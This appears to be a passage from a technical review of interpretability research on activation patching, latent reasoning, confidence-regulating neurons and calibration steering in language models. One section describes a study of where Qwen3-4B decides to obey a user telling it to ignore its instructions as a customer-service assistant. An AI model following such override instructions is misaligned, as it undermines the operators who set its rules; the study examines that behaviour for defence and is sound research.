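The study's controls cannot rule this out because they all test repair. Equivalent controls for corruption would insert vectors from a different prompt, or from another correct run of the same prompt, into a correct run. If these also made most runs false, the content of the false donor would not matter. Akarlar compares the corruption rate with the 10.4% baseline, which is the share of new runs that were *correct*. The relevant comparison is the share that were false, which could have been as high as 89.6% for these eight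 prompts. Among the original completions of all 27 split prompts, 55% were false.

The full results suggest an even simpler explanation. The paper lists, for every layer, how many runs changed to the other kind of answer and how many ended as neither. Adding these up over the 672 trials in each direction gives the final outcomes:

| Final answer | False run with a correct donor | Correct run with a false donor |
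|---|---|---|
| Correct | 107 (16%) | 105 (16%) |
| False | 453 (67%) | 457 (68%) |
| Neither | 112 (17%) | 110 (16%) |

The two columns are almost identical. On average, about one run in six ended correctly, whether the recipient had started correctly and received a false vector or started falsely and received a correct one. That rate is within the interval for new runs without any transplant. The large asymmetry arises because the study counts false answers in one direction and correct answers in the other, and these prompts mostly lead to false answers.

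One would expect this pattern if the patched runs were in effect fresh samples from the same prompt. Some transplants may have changed nothing, because two runs that begin with the same token have identical vectors at that token, and both sample completions for the Amazon prompt begin with "it". The runs can still end differently if the rest of the text is sampled at random. An attractor that captures two-thirds of all disturbed runs would also fit the table, but nothing in the data favors that explanation. The missing test is to write a correct run's own vector back at the same step, let the model continue under the same sampling rule, and count how often the answer becomes false.

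Transplants with equal and opposite effects can still flip answers mainly in one direction if one kind of run starts closer to the boundary between answers. In the number experiment, the logit of "7" minus that of "5" was 0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it. Copying the edited run's cache for layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run lowered this difference by 0.285, and copying in the other direction raised it by 0.287. Only the second transplant changed the answer, because the difference in the edited run was already close to zero. Huang and Liu could see that the two effects were about equal because they recorded the logits as well as the chosen number.

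Split prompts are probably close to such a boundary, since the model gives both answers without intervention. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* that the more uncertain a model is at a token, the more easily researchers can steer it there. An experiment that uses only split prompts may therefore make answers look easier to change than they usually are.

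Researchers can separate damage from transfer by tracking the donor's answer instead of counting errors. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) did this with models that write a row of meaningless dots before answering, which gives them extra positions for computation. The researchers transplanted the cache for 100 dots between addition problems that shared one number but required the model to recall a different fact to find the other. The donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible outputs, but the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases. Most of the changed answers matched neither problem. The dots clearly carried information about the donor's answer, but an error count would have measured mainly the damage.

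### Swapping the state before a candidate is named

A reasoning model often mentions several possible answers before it settles on one. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether the model's vectors during such reasoning contain the final answer or only the candidate it is about to name. In their synthetic task, Qwen3.5-4B works through rules to choose among several candidates. At the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. In Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, however, with a different kind of probe and other positions, the final answer was easier to decode than the next answer mentioned.

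Han and colleagues first tried steering to test whether these vectors control the answer. They pushed the vector at layer 20 in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. To check the method, they applied the push where the model writes its final answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. The code was working, because the same method changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases before a mention. But steering failed even where the model writes its answer, so it cannot test whether the answer depends on earlier vectors, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it.

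They then replaced the whole layer-20 vector before a mention of one candidate, B, with the vector from before a mention of another candidate, C, in the same text.

| Inserted vector | Next mention is C | Next mention is B | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 99.8% | 397 |
| From before a mention of C | 70.0% | 27.7% | 397 |
| From a random position in the text | 8.6% | 52.4% | 397 |
| From another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% | 162 |
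| Noise of matched size | 0.3% | 99.0% | 397 |

The vector from a random position is the most useful control here. It stopped the model from naming B in almost half of the cases but seldom made it name C, so disturbance alone does not explain the 70%. Noise had almost no effect, so it would have been a much weaker control.

The main objection, which Han and colleagues raise themselves, is that a successful swap is largely expected. Just before a name appears, the full vector must contain whatever the later layers need to produce that name. The swap resembles the late transplants at the last position in the layer sweeps, where the donor's vector already determines the next word.

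The final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap, or about two cases against one. After a successful swap, the text names a different candidate, and that name is available to the model at every later token, but the model still reached the same conclusion. It solved 98.7% of these problems, and the rules remain in the prompt, so it may have worked out the answer again from them. Changing what a model is about to say is therefore different from changing what it will conclude, at least in a task where it can return to the evidence. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they did not decide beforehand how small an effect would count as none.

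### Transplanting reasoning that never becomes text

Some experimental models use latent reasoning, which produces no words. The model's final vector at one position becomes the input at the next, in place of a token. After a fixed number of these steps, the model writes its answer. Until then, no information passes forward through generated text, so transplanting all the latent vectors should replace all of this reasoning.

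In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) transplanted latent vectors in models that use six of them. They moved all six from one problem to another and compared the results with those from transplanting ordinary written reasoning. The table also shows what happened when they removed all the latent vectors.

| Intervention | Answers that changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer | Directional score |
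|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% | −0.15 | – |
| Transplant the latent sequence | 2.5% | −0.05 | 48.3% |
| Transplant written reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 | 30.0% |

The directional score measures shifts towards the donor's answer. The score of 48.3% does not support Chang and colleagues' conclusion that latent sequences transfer a reasoning plan better than written text does. If the score is the share of all cases in which the donor's answer became more likely, chance alone would produce about half. If it is the share of changed answers that matched the donor's, then the match rate is 48.3% of the 2.5% that changed, or about 1% of all cases, compared with 28.5% for written reasoning. The paper gives no sample size for this test and no comparison with an unrelated donor.

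More likely, the answers depended little on the latent vectors, since removing all of them changed only about one answer in ten. The vectors can still affect the output, because a small edit to them, calculated to make the correct answer more likely, changed 24.1% of answers. As with steering, this does not show that the model normally gets its answer from these vectors.

Latent transplants can work much better in smaller models. *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) used pairs of arithmetic problems in which a successful transplant produces an answer that is wrong for both. In one example, Alice has 5 red and 8 blue balls left in the recipient's problem, so the answer is 13. She has 11 red balls left in the donor's problem, so transplanting that number should change the recipient's answer to 19. In two latent-reasoning models based on GPT-2, transplanting the cached values from the latent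 steps produced the predicted answer in nearly every case. Transplanting only the keys had much less effect.

In 8-billion-parameter models, the same kind of transplant never produced the predicted answer. Transplanting the prompt's cache did so in 97 to 100% of cases, and that cache was sufficient even before the latent steps began. These models may have computed the answer while reading the problem or gone back to the prompt when writing the answer. In either case, the latent vectors did not hold the decisive information. Size is not the only factor, because three newly trained GPT-2 models answered accurately but did not reproduce the strong transfer through the latent values.

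The effect of a transplant also depends on its timing. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, corrupted one input of a two-step calculation in a three-layer model and then restored vectors from a correct run. Restoring the vector at the marker that opens the latent steps recovered up to 100% of the lost accuracy. Restoring the first latent vector recovered about 80%, and restoring the second in the earlier layers recovered about 70%. Restoring any later latent vector recovered nothing, although probes could still read the intermediate result there.

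Transplanting only the latent vectors therefore cannot show why so few answers changed in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Transplanting the prompt's cache between the same problems would show whether their models took the answer from the prompt instead.

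## Changing confidence without changing the answer

A transplant or a steering vector can change a model's answer along with its confidence, but confidence can also change while the answer stays the same. For example, temperature scaling with a constant above 1 lowers the probability of the most likely token without changing which token that is. Some neurons in the last layer of language models have almost exactly this effect.

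### Neurons that rescale the output

A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons. Each has an activation, which is a number that depends on the input, and a fixed vector of output weights. The block multiplies each neuron's activation by its vector and adds the results to the residual stream. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a group called entropy neurons. These neurons are puzzling because they have large output weights, which training penalises, but almost no direct effect on the logits.

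The reason is that the unembedding nearly ignores some directions. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and its unembedding shrinks about a dozen directions almost to zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. They still affect the output because of the final normalisation, which comes just before the unembedding:

LN(x) = γ × (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

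The mean and variance are taken over the entries of x, ε is a tiny constant, and γ and β are learned vectors. When an entropy neuron becomes more active, it makes x longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number. This shrinks the part of x that the unembedding uses, and therefore all the logits.

For example, suppose x has length 10 and gives "yes" a logit 2 higher than "no". The neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to x, in the ignored directions. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20, twice the old one, which halves the logit difference to about 1.

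| Length added in the ignored directions | 0 | 10 | 17.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole vector | 10 | 14.1 | 20 |
| Logit difference | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Probability of "yes" | 88% | 80% | 73% |

"Yes" remains the top choice throughout. The effect is the same as raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 2, except that the temperature can differ from one token to the next because the activation depends on the input.

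In practice the order of the logits can change slightly. The neurons also write outside the ignored directions, and the normalisation adds β after the division, so β's contribution to the logits does not shrink. Either effect could swap two nearly tied tokens. A program that samples at random would also pick "no" in 27% of cases instead of 12%.

At the report position, this mechanism would make Gemma less likely to output "Almost certain", but that phrase would normally remain its top choice, so the stated confidence would stay the same.

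### Holding the normalisation fixed

To check that entropy neurons work through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. They did this twice, once letting the normalisation recompute its divisor and once pinning the divisor to its original value:

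total effect = average of |L(x′, s(x′)) − L(x, s(x))|

direct effect = average of |L(x′, s(x)) − L(x, s(x))|

Here x′ is the final vector after the ablation, s is the divisor and L is the loss. The quantity 1 − direct/total estimates the share of the effect that passes through the normalisation. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the direct and total effects were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, in some cases only a small fraction of it. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

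One of the strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It also lowers confidence on repeated text, where models become very confident about the next token. The researchers showed GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the repeat, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass. This reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%.

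Part of the signal comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current text and help continue it. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of them, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level during the first pass. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that the tests of this link covered only artificial repetition and short repeated phrases, so it may not hold when a model has to reconcile a document with what it learned in training.

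Large weights in the ignored directions identify a neuron as a candidate for regulating confidence, but only an intervention can show that it does. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examined versions of GPT-2 without the normalisation and found that the same neurons still had large weights pointing mostly into those directions, even though they could no longer act through the normalisation.

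*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It concluded that these neurons cannot explain why the two versions differ in confidence. But this comparison is based on weights, and the same neuron could be more active in one version than in the other.

Ablating entropy neurons can also change what a model answers. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), ablating them changed whether models relied on the prompt or on stored knowledge, and did so more often than ablating random sets of neurons. Rescaling alone could not change the most likely token, so these neurons must also have some other effect, perhaps through the small part of their output that the unembedding maps to logits.

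### Neurons that shift the output towards common tokens

A model with little information about the next token can fall back on how common each token is in general. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, the output distribution tended to be closer to these overall frequencies when its entropy was higher (a correlation of −0.63 between entropy and distance). Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that control this distance, which they call token-frequency neurons. Such a neuron changes each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency f:

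z(j) ← z(j) + c × (log f(j) − mean of log f)

To isolate a neuron's effect through the frequency direction, the researchers ablated the neuron and then reset the logits' component along that direction to its original value. For token-frequency neurons, this reset removed much of the ablation's effect.

Unlike rescaling, this shift can easily change the top choice. Suppose a rare word's logit is 0.5 higher than that of a word 100 times as common. With c = 0.2, the shift raises the common word's logit by 0.2 × ln 100 ≈ 0.92 relative to the rare word's, so the common word now has the higher logit.

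Unexpectedly, one neuron in Pythia lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This brings the output closer to the tokens' overall frequencies because Pythia, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies.

### Components that affect both accuracy and confidence

Entropy neurons act at the end of the network, after most of the computation that determines the answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the earlier components that produce an answer also produce the information about how likely it is to be right.

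The researchers measured confidence with a probe. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and recorded the share that were correct. They then trained a logistic classifier to predict this share from the last-layer vector at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. The study covered eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

The first test was causal tracing on 100 factual questions. The researchers set the embeddings of the subject's tokens to zero and restored one clean vector at a time. If the same components produce both the answer and the confidence, each restoration should recover the correct answer's probability and the probe's confidence equally. This prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in the answer's probability for most questions. The important vectors formed two groups, one at the subject's tokens in early layers and one at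 the last token in later layers. But attention often moved information about the answer and about confidence to the last token in different layers, and most restorations affected the probe more than the answer. On a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" made the answer "Google" less likely but raised the probe's confidence.

In the second test, the researchers set the output of one attention or feed-forward block to zero and compared the change in accuracy with the change in the probe. The two changes matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Removing random groups of blocks gave the same result in all but one combination.

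"Better than chance" is a weak standard here, because chance means shuffling the blocks at random. The change in the probe typically explained only a third of the variance in accuracy (a median R² of 0.33). General damage could also account for some of the match. Teplica and colleagues note that removing an early or late feed-forward block sometimes destroys a model's ability to write coherent text, which would lower accuracy and could also disturb the probe. The probe takes as input the vector from which the model produces its first answer token, so almost anything that disrupts this vector can affect both measures. Removing a whole block also can't distinguish one shared mechanism from two separate mechanisms within that block.

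The results for stated confidence are very different. Zhao and colleagues used the same method to find the components of Qwen 2.5 3B that raise its stated confidence and those that retrieve its answer. Only three components appeared in both top-ten lists. This does not contradict the SCIURus study, which used a probe trained to predict accuracy, not the confidence a model states. Together, the two studies suggest that information about accuracy comes from the components that produce the answer, while other components largely determine stated confidence.

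### A correctness direction in a diffusion model

Diffusion language models start with a row of hidden tokens, predict all of them at once, and reveal the ones with the highest probabilities first. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) studied one of these models, LLaDA 8B, on arithmetic word problems with spelling errors. They measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities its tokens had when they were revealed.

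Swapping letters in the problems lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. The AUROC of this confidence was 0.575, close to chance. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.610 to 0.133 but did not change the AUROC. A linear probe on the vectors at the answer tokens reached an AUROC of 0.665, so the model contained information about correctness that its confidence did not reflect.

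The researchers then steered along the probe's direction. If u is the probe's weight vector, they added

α × u / ‖u‖²

to the vector at every answer token, which raises the probe's score by exactly α. The score is a logit, so α = 4 multiplies the odds of correctness, as the probe estimates them, by about 55. They varied α from −4 to 4 on 200 problems, keeping the model's answer fixed, and measured the log-probability the model gave to that answer.

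Pushing towards "correct" made the model's own answer slightly less likely. Its log-probability fell by 0.0016 for each unit of α, while random vectors of the same length raised it by about 0.0003. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but very small. At α = 4, the answer's probability is multiplied by 0.994, so 98.0% would become 97.4%. The effect may be small partly because the push was small, since u/‖u‖² is the shortest vector that raises the probe's score by one unit.

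The effect was about the same for right and wrong answers, so its size would not help distinguish them. The probability of the correct answer did not change measurably. When Yadav and colleagues let the model generate new answers to 100 other problems under the same steering, accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 0.4 percentage points per unit of α, much as it did with random directions. They conclude that the direction influences confidence but not correctness. However, the steering could have changed individual answers without changing accuracy, by correcting some and spoiling as many others.

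### Steering as a remedy for overconfidence

Rescaling the logits can make confidence match accuracy without changing the top answer, but in a yes/no task, rescaling by a single constant cannot improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If the same components produce both the answer and the information about its accuracy, editing them may change the answer, so reading a confidence score from them with a probe is safer. Where stated confidence has a separate direction, researchers can use it to change the rating after the model has answered. In LLaDA, the correctness direction was more useful for reading than for steering, but even the probe did worse than generating a second answer and checking whether the two agreed, which had an AUROC of 0.711.

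Zhao and colleagues tested steering on stated confidence by editing the ten components that contribute most to high ratings. From each component's output at the report position, they subtracted a multiple of the average difference between its output after a wrong answer and its output after the correct one. They also tried replacing the outputs with fixed averages. The answer was already in the prompt, so neither edit could change it. The table compares the calibration errors with those from Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and converts its ratings to probabilities with a fitted logistic curve.

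| Model and questions | No correction | Best steering | Fixed averages | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.026 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.374 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling had the lowest calibration error in every row. It was also tested on questions it was not fitted to, while the steering column shows the best of several strengths on the full dataset. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that steering beats such methods. They present its reduction in error as further evidence that they found the right components, but any edit that lowers the ratings of a very overconfident model will reduce this error.

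The Brier score helps detect a correction that only lowers the ratings, because it also depends on how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For Llama on PopQA, fixed averages gave a calibration error of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161. Moderate steering had a higher calibration error, 0.063, but a better (lower) Brier score, 0.146. The fixed averages probably removed information about individual questions that steering preserved.

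A more precise approach is to choose a different push for each question. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar used a probe to estimate how likely the model was to solve a problem. Then, in a separate run where the model only rated its confidence, they steered the rating towards that estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points in Mistral 7B, from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

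Steering the confidence rating in a separate run matters because larger changes in confidence came with lower accuracy when the researchers steered a run in which the model also solved the problem. The method gets its information about each question from the probe, and steering only makes the model output it. An application could display the probe's estimate directly, so the useful comparison is between the steered rating and that estimate. Miao and Ungar compared the steered rating with the original rating, the token probabilities and a prompting method.

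Intervening while a model is answering can change its answers, so this has to be checked. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, switched off six to eight attention heads, chosen because they supported confident errors or did not support confident right answers. Calibration improved on five multiple-choice tests while accuracy held up, although some individual answers may have changed. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) instead steers models towards more confident states, which corrects many hesitant errors but can reinforce confident ones.

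Some methods improve calibration partly by changing the answers. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) trained a probe to predict how much each option's probability should rise or fall, and added this correction to the model's output probabilities. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, the calibration error fell from 18.5 to 3.3 percentage points and accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.2%. The method reads the residual stream but does not edit it, so these results are not evidence that steering works. When Miao and colleagues edited the model's vectors by removing one learned feature at a time, the calibration error changed by about 0.01 percentage points on average across 300 features. Information about correctness seems to be spread over many features, whereas a single entropy neuron can have a large effect on confidence.

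Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, steered models using directions for ambiguity, a possible cause of uncertainty. A question such as "Where is the bank?" has two readings, so a model should be less sure of its answer. The researchers computed the directions by subtracting the average vectors of clarified sentences from those of ambiguous ones. Adding these directions made models somewhat more likely to call a sentence ambiguous, especially when it was ambiguous, but only occasionally improved calibration.

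Nikas and colleagues also used these directions in training. They fine-tuned the models with a penalty on changes to internal vectors outside the space the directions span. This improved calibration more than steering, ordinary fine-tuning, or the same penalty with a random space of the same size, and accuracy hardly changed. The random-space control shows that the benefit did not come only from restricting how much the vectors could change.

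## What a successful or failed transplant shows about location

If a transplant at one layer changes a decision, the decision depends on something in the transplanted vector. The model may have computed the decision at that layer (computation), or it may have computed it earlier and only be carrying it forward (transport). Failed interventions are ambiguous too, because a model can use a vector in normal runs and still give the same answer without it.

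### A decision in transit

A transplant after layer 24 replaces both what that layer's attention and feed-forward blocks added and everything already in the residual stream before it. If the vector entering layer 24 already contained the decision, the transplant can succeed even if layer 24 contributed nothing. The swap just before a reasoning model names a candidate has the same limitation, since it changes the name without showing where the model chose it.

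Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, tested the two blocks separately in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Their prompts cast the model as a customer-service assistant and had a user tell it to ignore its instructions. In runs where the model obeyed the user, they replaced one block's output at the last prompt token with its average from runs where the model had resisted, and counted how often the model then resisted.

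| Layer | Whole vector | Attention output only | Feed-forward output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |

At layer 24, either output alone had only about 24% of the whole vector's effect. Wen and colleagues conclude that the decision mostly comes from earlier layers, and that layer 24 is an effective place to change the decision rather than the place where the model computes it.

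This is probably right, but shares of flipped decisions do not simply add up. Suppose a decision flips once the logit difference moves by 4, and each of the two outputs moves it by 3. Neither output flips the decision alone, but together they do, without any contribution from the incoming vector. Patching both outputs together would test this. The researchers also did not split layers 17 to 23, so the table has a gap where the whole vector's effect rises from 15.5% to 90.5%. They say the signal builds up progressively, but one of those layers could have added most of it.

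*Activation Transport Operators* (2025) looks for the source of information more directly, by fitting a linear map that predicts a later residual stream vector from an earlier one. If the map predicts well and passes causal tests, the paper attributes the later information to transport from the earlier vector. If the map fails, the paper attributes the information to new computation. But a map that reads only one position would also fail when attention brings in existing information from another position, so a failure alone doesn't establish that the information was newly computed.

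*Weight Patching* (2026) copies weights instead of vectors from a specialised model into the base model it came from. Because a vector contains the results of all earlier layers, while a component's weights belong only to that component, the paper uses weights to find the source of a behaviour and activation patching only to trace where the signal goes afterwards. The method needs a pair of related models, such as a model before and after training to state its confidence.

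### Directions that open an unused route

A transplant can be more selective and copy only the part of a vector that lies along one direction v, of length 1:

h ← h + ((h_donor − h) · v) v

This would allow researchers to swap confidence, for example, and leave the topic of the question alone. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected output through a route that the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input x by way of three hidden numbers:

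h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = h₃ − 2h₂

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The output ignores h₁, although h₁ varies with the input. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero. Now take a recipient with x = 1 and a donor with x = −1:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Recipient with the donor's h₁ and h₂ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
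| Recipient with only the donor's h₁ − h₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last patch copies the difference between h₁ and h₂ and leaves their sum at 1. This sets h₂ to 1, a value it never takes without intervention, and the output changes to the donor's. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that h₁ − h₂ carries the input. Copying both numbers in full has no effect, which shows that this conclusion is wrong.

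Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. Patching along the trained direction inside layer 8's feed-forward block reduced the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Removing that part should make no difference if the direction carries the information, because the part cannot affect the block's output.

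They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because every signal at a given position and layer must pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass a feed-forward block. A direction trained there reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, meaning it usually reversed the preference, and by 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the next heads in the circuit ignore. Because they consider an effect on the output insufficient evidence by itself, they also confirmed that the heads known to produce the signal write along this direction.

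The protection is weaker in the confidence experiments because later tokens can attend to the answer directly, so information about it can reach them without passing through the residual stream at the newline that follows.

### Training that inflates an effect

The residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole vector it came from, which scored 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector, so one part can exceed the total only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

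In their two-dimensional example, the donor differs from the recipient by (1, 0), and the output increases by 1 for each unit along either axis. Transplanting the whole vector raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the state by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by about 1.21. The extra increase comes from movement along the second axis, where the donor and recipient do not differ. If the output responds only to the second axis, transplanting the whole vector has no effect, but patching along the best single direction still raises the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this pattern.

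Training tends to find such directions when it rewards a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in the final vector at the last position, where transplanting the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. Directions trained with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, had a median effect 1.6 to 3.0 times as large as the whole vector's, depending on the model. When the researchers started from the same directions but trained them to match the whole vector's effect, the result was typically within 3% of it, so most of the excess came from the training target.

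In six models with up to a billion parameters, patching along directions trained with cross-entropy had significantly larger effects than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. When the researchers patched the activation after layer 10 at the verb "cherished" in one film review, the whole vector produced about 9% of the effect of replacing the input, and the trained direction produced 86%. Most of this difference disappeared when they froze the attention weights, so the direction worked mainly by changing how much later positions attended to the verb.

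The trained direction had a significant positive effect at 4,300 locations where the whole vector had none, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz advise against treating them as evidence that the network uses the location. They recommend reporting the whole vector's effect next to that of any trained direction, and repeating the test with frozen attention.

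Researchers disagree about how to interpret effects that only a trained direction produces. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defends the view that they can reveal real causal structure that is normally latent. Comparing the trained direction with the whole vector does not settle this disagreement, but it is enough to assess a claim about location, because showing that the model could use a route does not show that it did.

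The confidence swaps in Gemma transplanted whole vectors, so training cannot have inflated their effect. Gemma's steering directions were differences between means, which are also not trained to produce an effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched along such differences, the summed effect was 0.88 times that of the whole vector. However, they did not test steering, and a steering vector can be much longer than any natural difference.

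### Losses that the model makes up for

Erasing a vector may have little effect because other parts of the model compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Backup heads are one source of self-repair, and the normalisation step is another. Removing a component's output often makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and makes the remaining contributions larger.

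A third source is neurons that normally oppose the erased component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined an attention head in Pythia 160M that sits just before the last feed-forward block. On many tokens, the neuron that compensated most for the loss of this head normally pushed against the model's output, and pushed less without the head. Suppose the head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit and the neuron subtracts 0.8. If the neuron subtracts only 0.2 without the head, the logit falls by 1.4 instead of 2.0, and the head looks less important than it is.

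The source of the compensation affects what can be concluded about location. A backup head can supply the missing information from a second place, whereas the neuron in this example only stops producing an opposing effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition comes from a connection already present in the undamaged model, not from a response to the damage. On the task with John and Mary, all seven heads that followed the relation the paper predicts showed this kind of opposition.

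Both kinds of compensation can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia 410M, one at a time. The backup heads responded more strongly, while the heads that suppress copying weakened until they suppressed almost nothing. With little suppression left to release, further removals would presumably have shown more of their true effect. Cutting only the direct path from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not make the backups respond, so the loss of direct input is not what activates them.

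Erasing components jointly can reveal backups that are hard to detect by erasing one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the three main heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 Small, then measures how much the effect of erasing each remaining head increases. In the intact model, the effect of erasing single heads barely separated the eight known backup heads from the others, with an AUROC of 0.60. Removing the main heads first raised the AUROC to 0.94.

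The same reasoning applies to positions. In Gemma's error-detection experiment, erasing the newline together with other positions revealed a dependence on the newline that erasing it alone had not. The failed erasure in Magistral may have the same explanation. Removing more of the model also causes more general damage, so joint erasure needs to be compared with removing equally many unrelated parts.

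### Detection without control

The direction that detects a behaviour can differ from the direction that changes it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* gave Gemma 2 2B questions about real entities and questions about invented ones, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000), yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. The difference between the two groups' mean vectors also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the residual stream made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

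A likely reason is that the output depends mostly on other parts of the vector. Near the last layer, the model gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the invented name, and removing the detection direction hardly changed that probability. Another learned feature responds to unknown names, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not increase refusals either.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* contrasts this with a choice of output format, where a single direction both detected and controlled the behaviour. The model always wrapped its JSON in code-fence marks. Taking the unembedding vector for an opening brace, subtracting the one for the fence, and adding the result in layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every reply. None of 100 random directions did this, nor did any of 10 directions from irrelevant token pairs. The effect is clearly specific, but the direction comes from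 the unembedding and was added near the end of the model's 26 layers. It may simply have raised the brace's logit, which would not show where the model chooses the format.

The paper's main geometric result is less convincing than its steering result. It reports a cosine similarity of 0.12 between a detection direction and a refusal direction, and values up to 0.20 in other models. Each direction is the difference between the average unembedding vectors of two hand-picked sets of tokens, and some tokens are used in both directions. "I" is on the positive side of both, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all the tokens had perpendicular vectors of equal length, this overlap alone would give a similarity of 0.11.

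The hand-picked detection direction reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40% without any false refusals on 50 real questions, so "failed control" is too strong a description here too. A version rotated by 15° towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% on 30 obviously invented entities and from 13% to 60% on 30 subtler ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. That test did not include the unrotated direction. In the trial used to choose the angle, on only 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction achieved 85% and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question.

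### Steering where the natural state has no effect

Shih and colleagues' experiments with damaged worked examples show the opposite mismatch. Steering with a very long vector had a large effect at a layer where transplanting the correct prompt's own vector had almost none. The transplant scored 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama, on a scale where 1 is the effect of transplanting it at that layer and every layer above. Transplanting at all those layers produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in each model.

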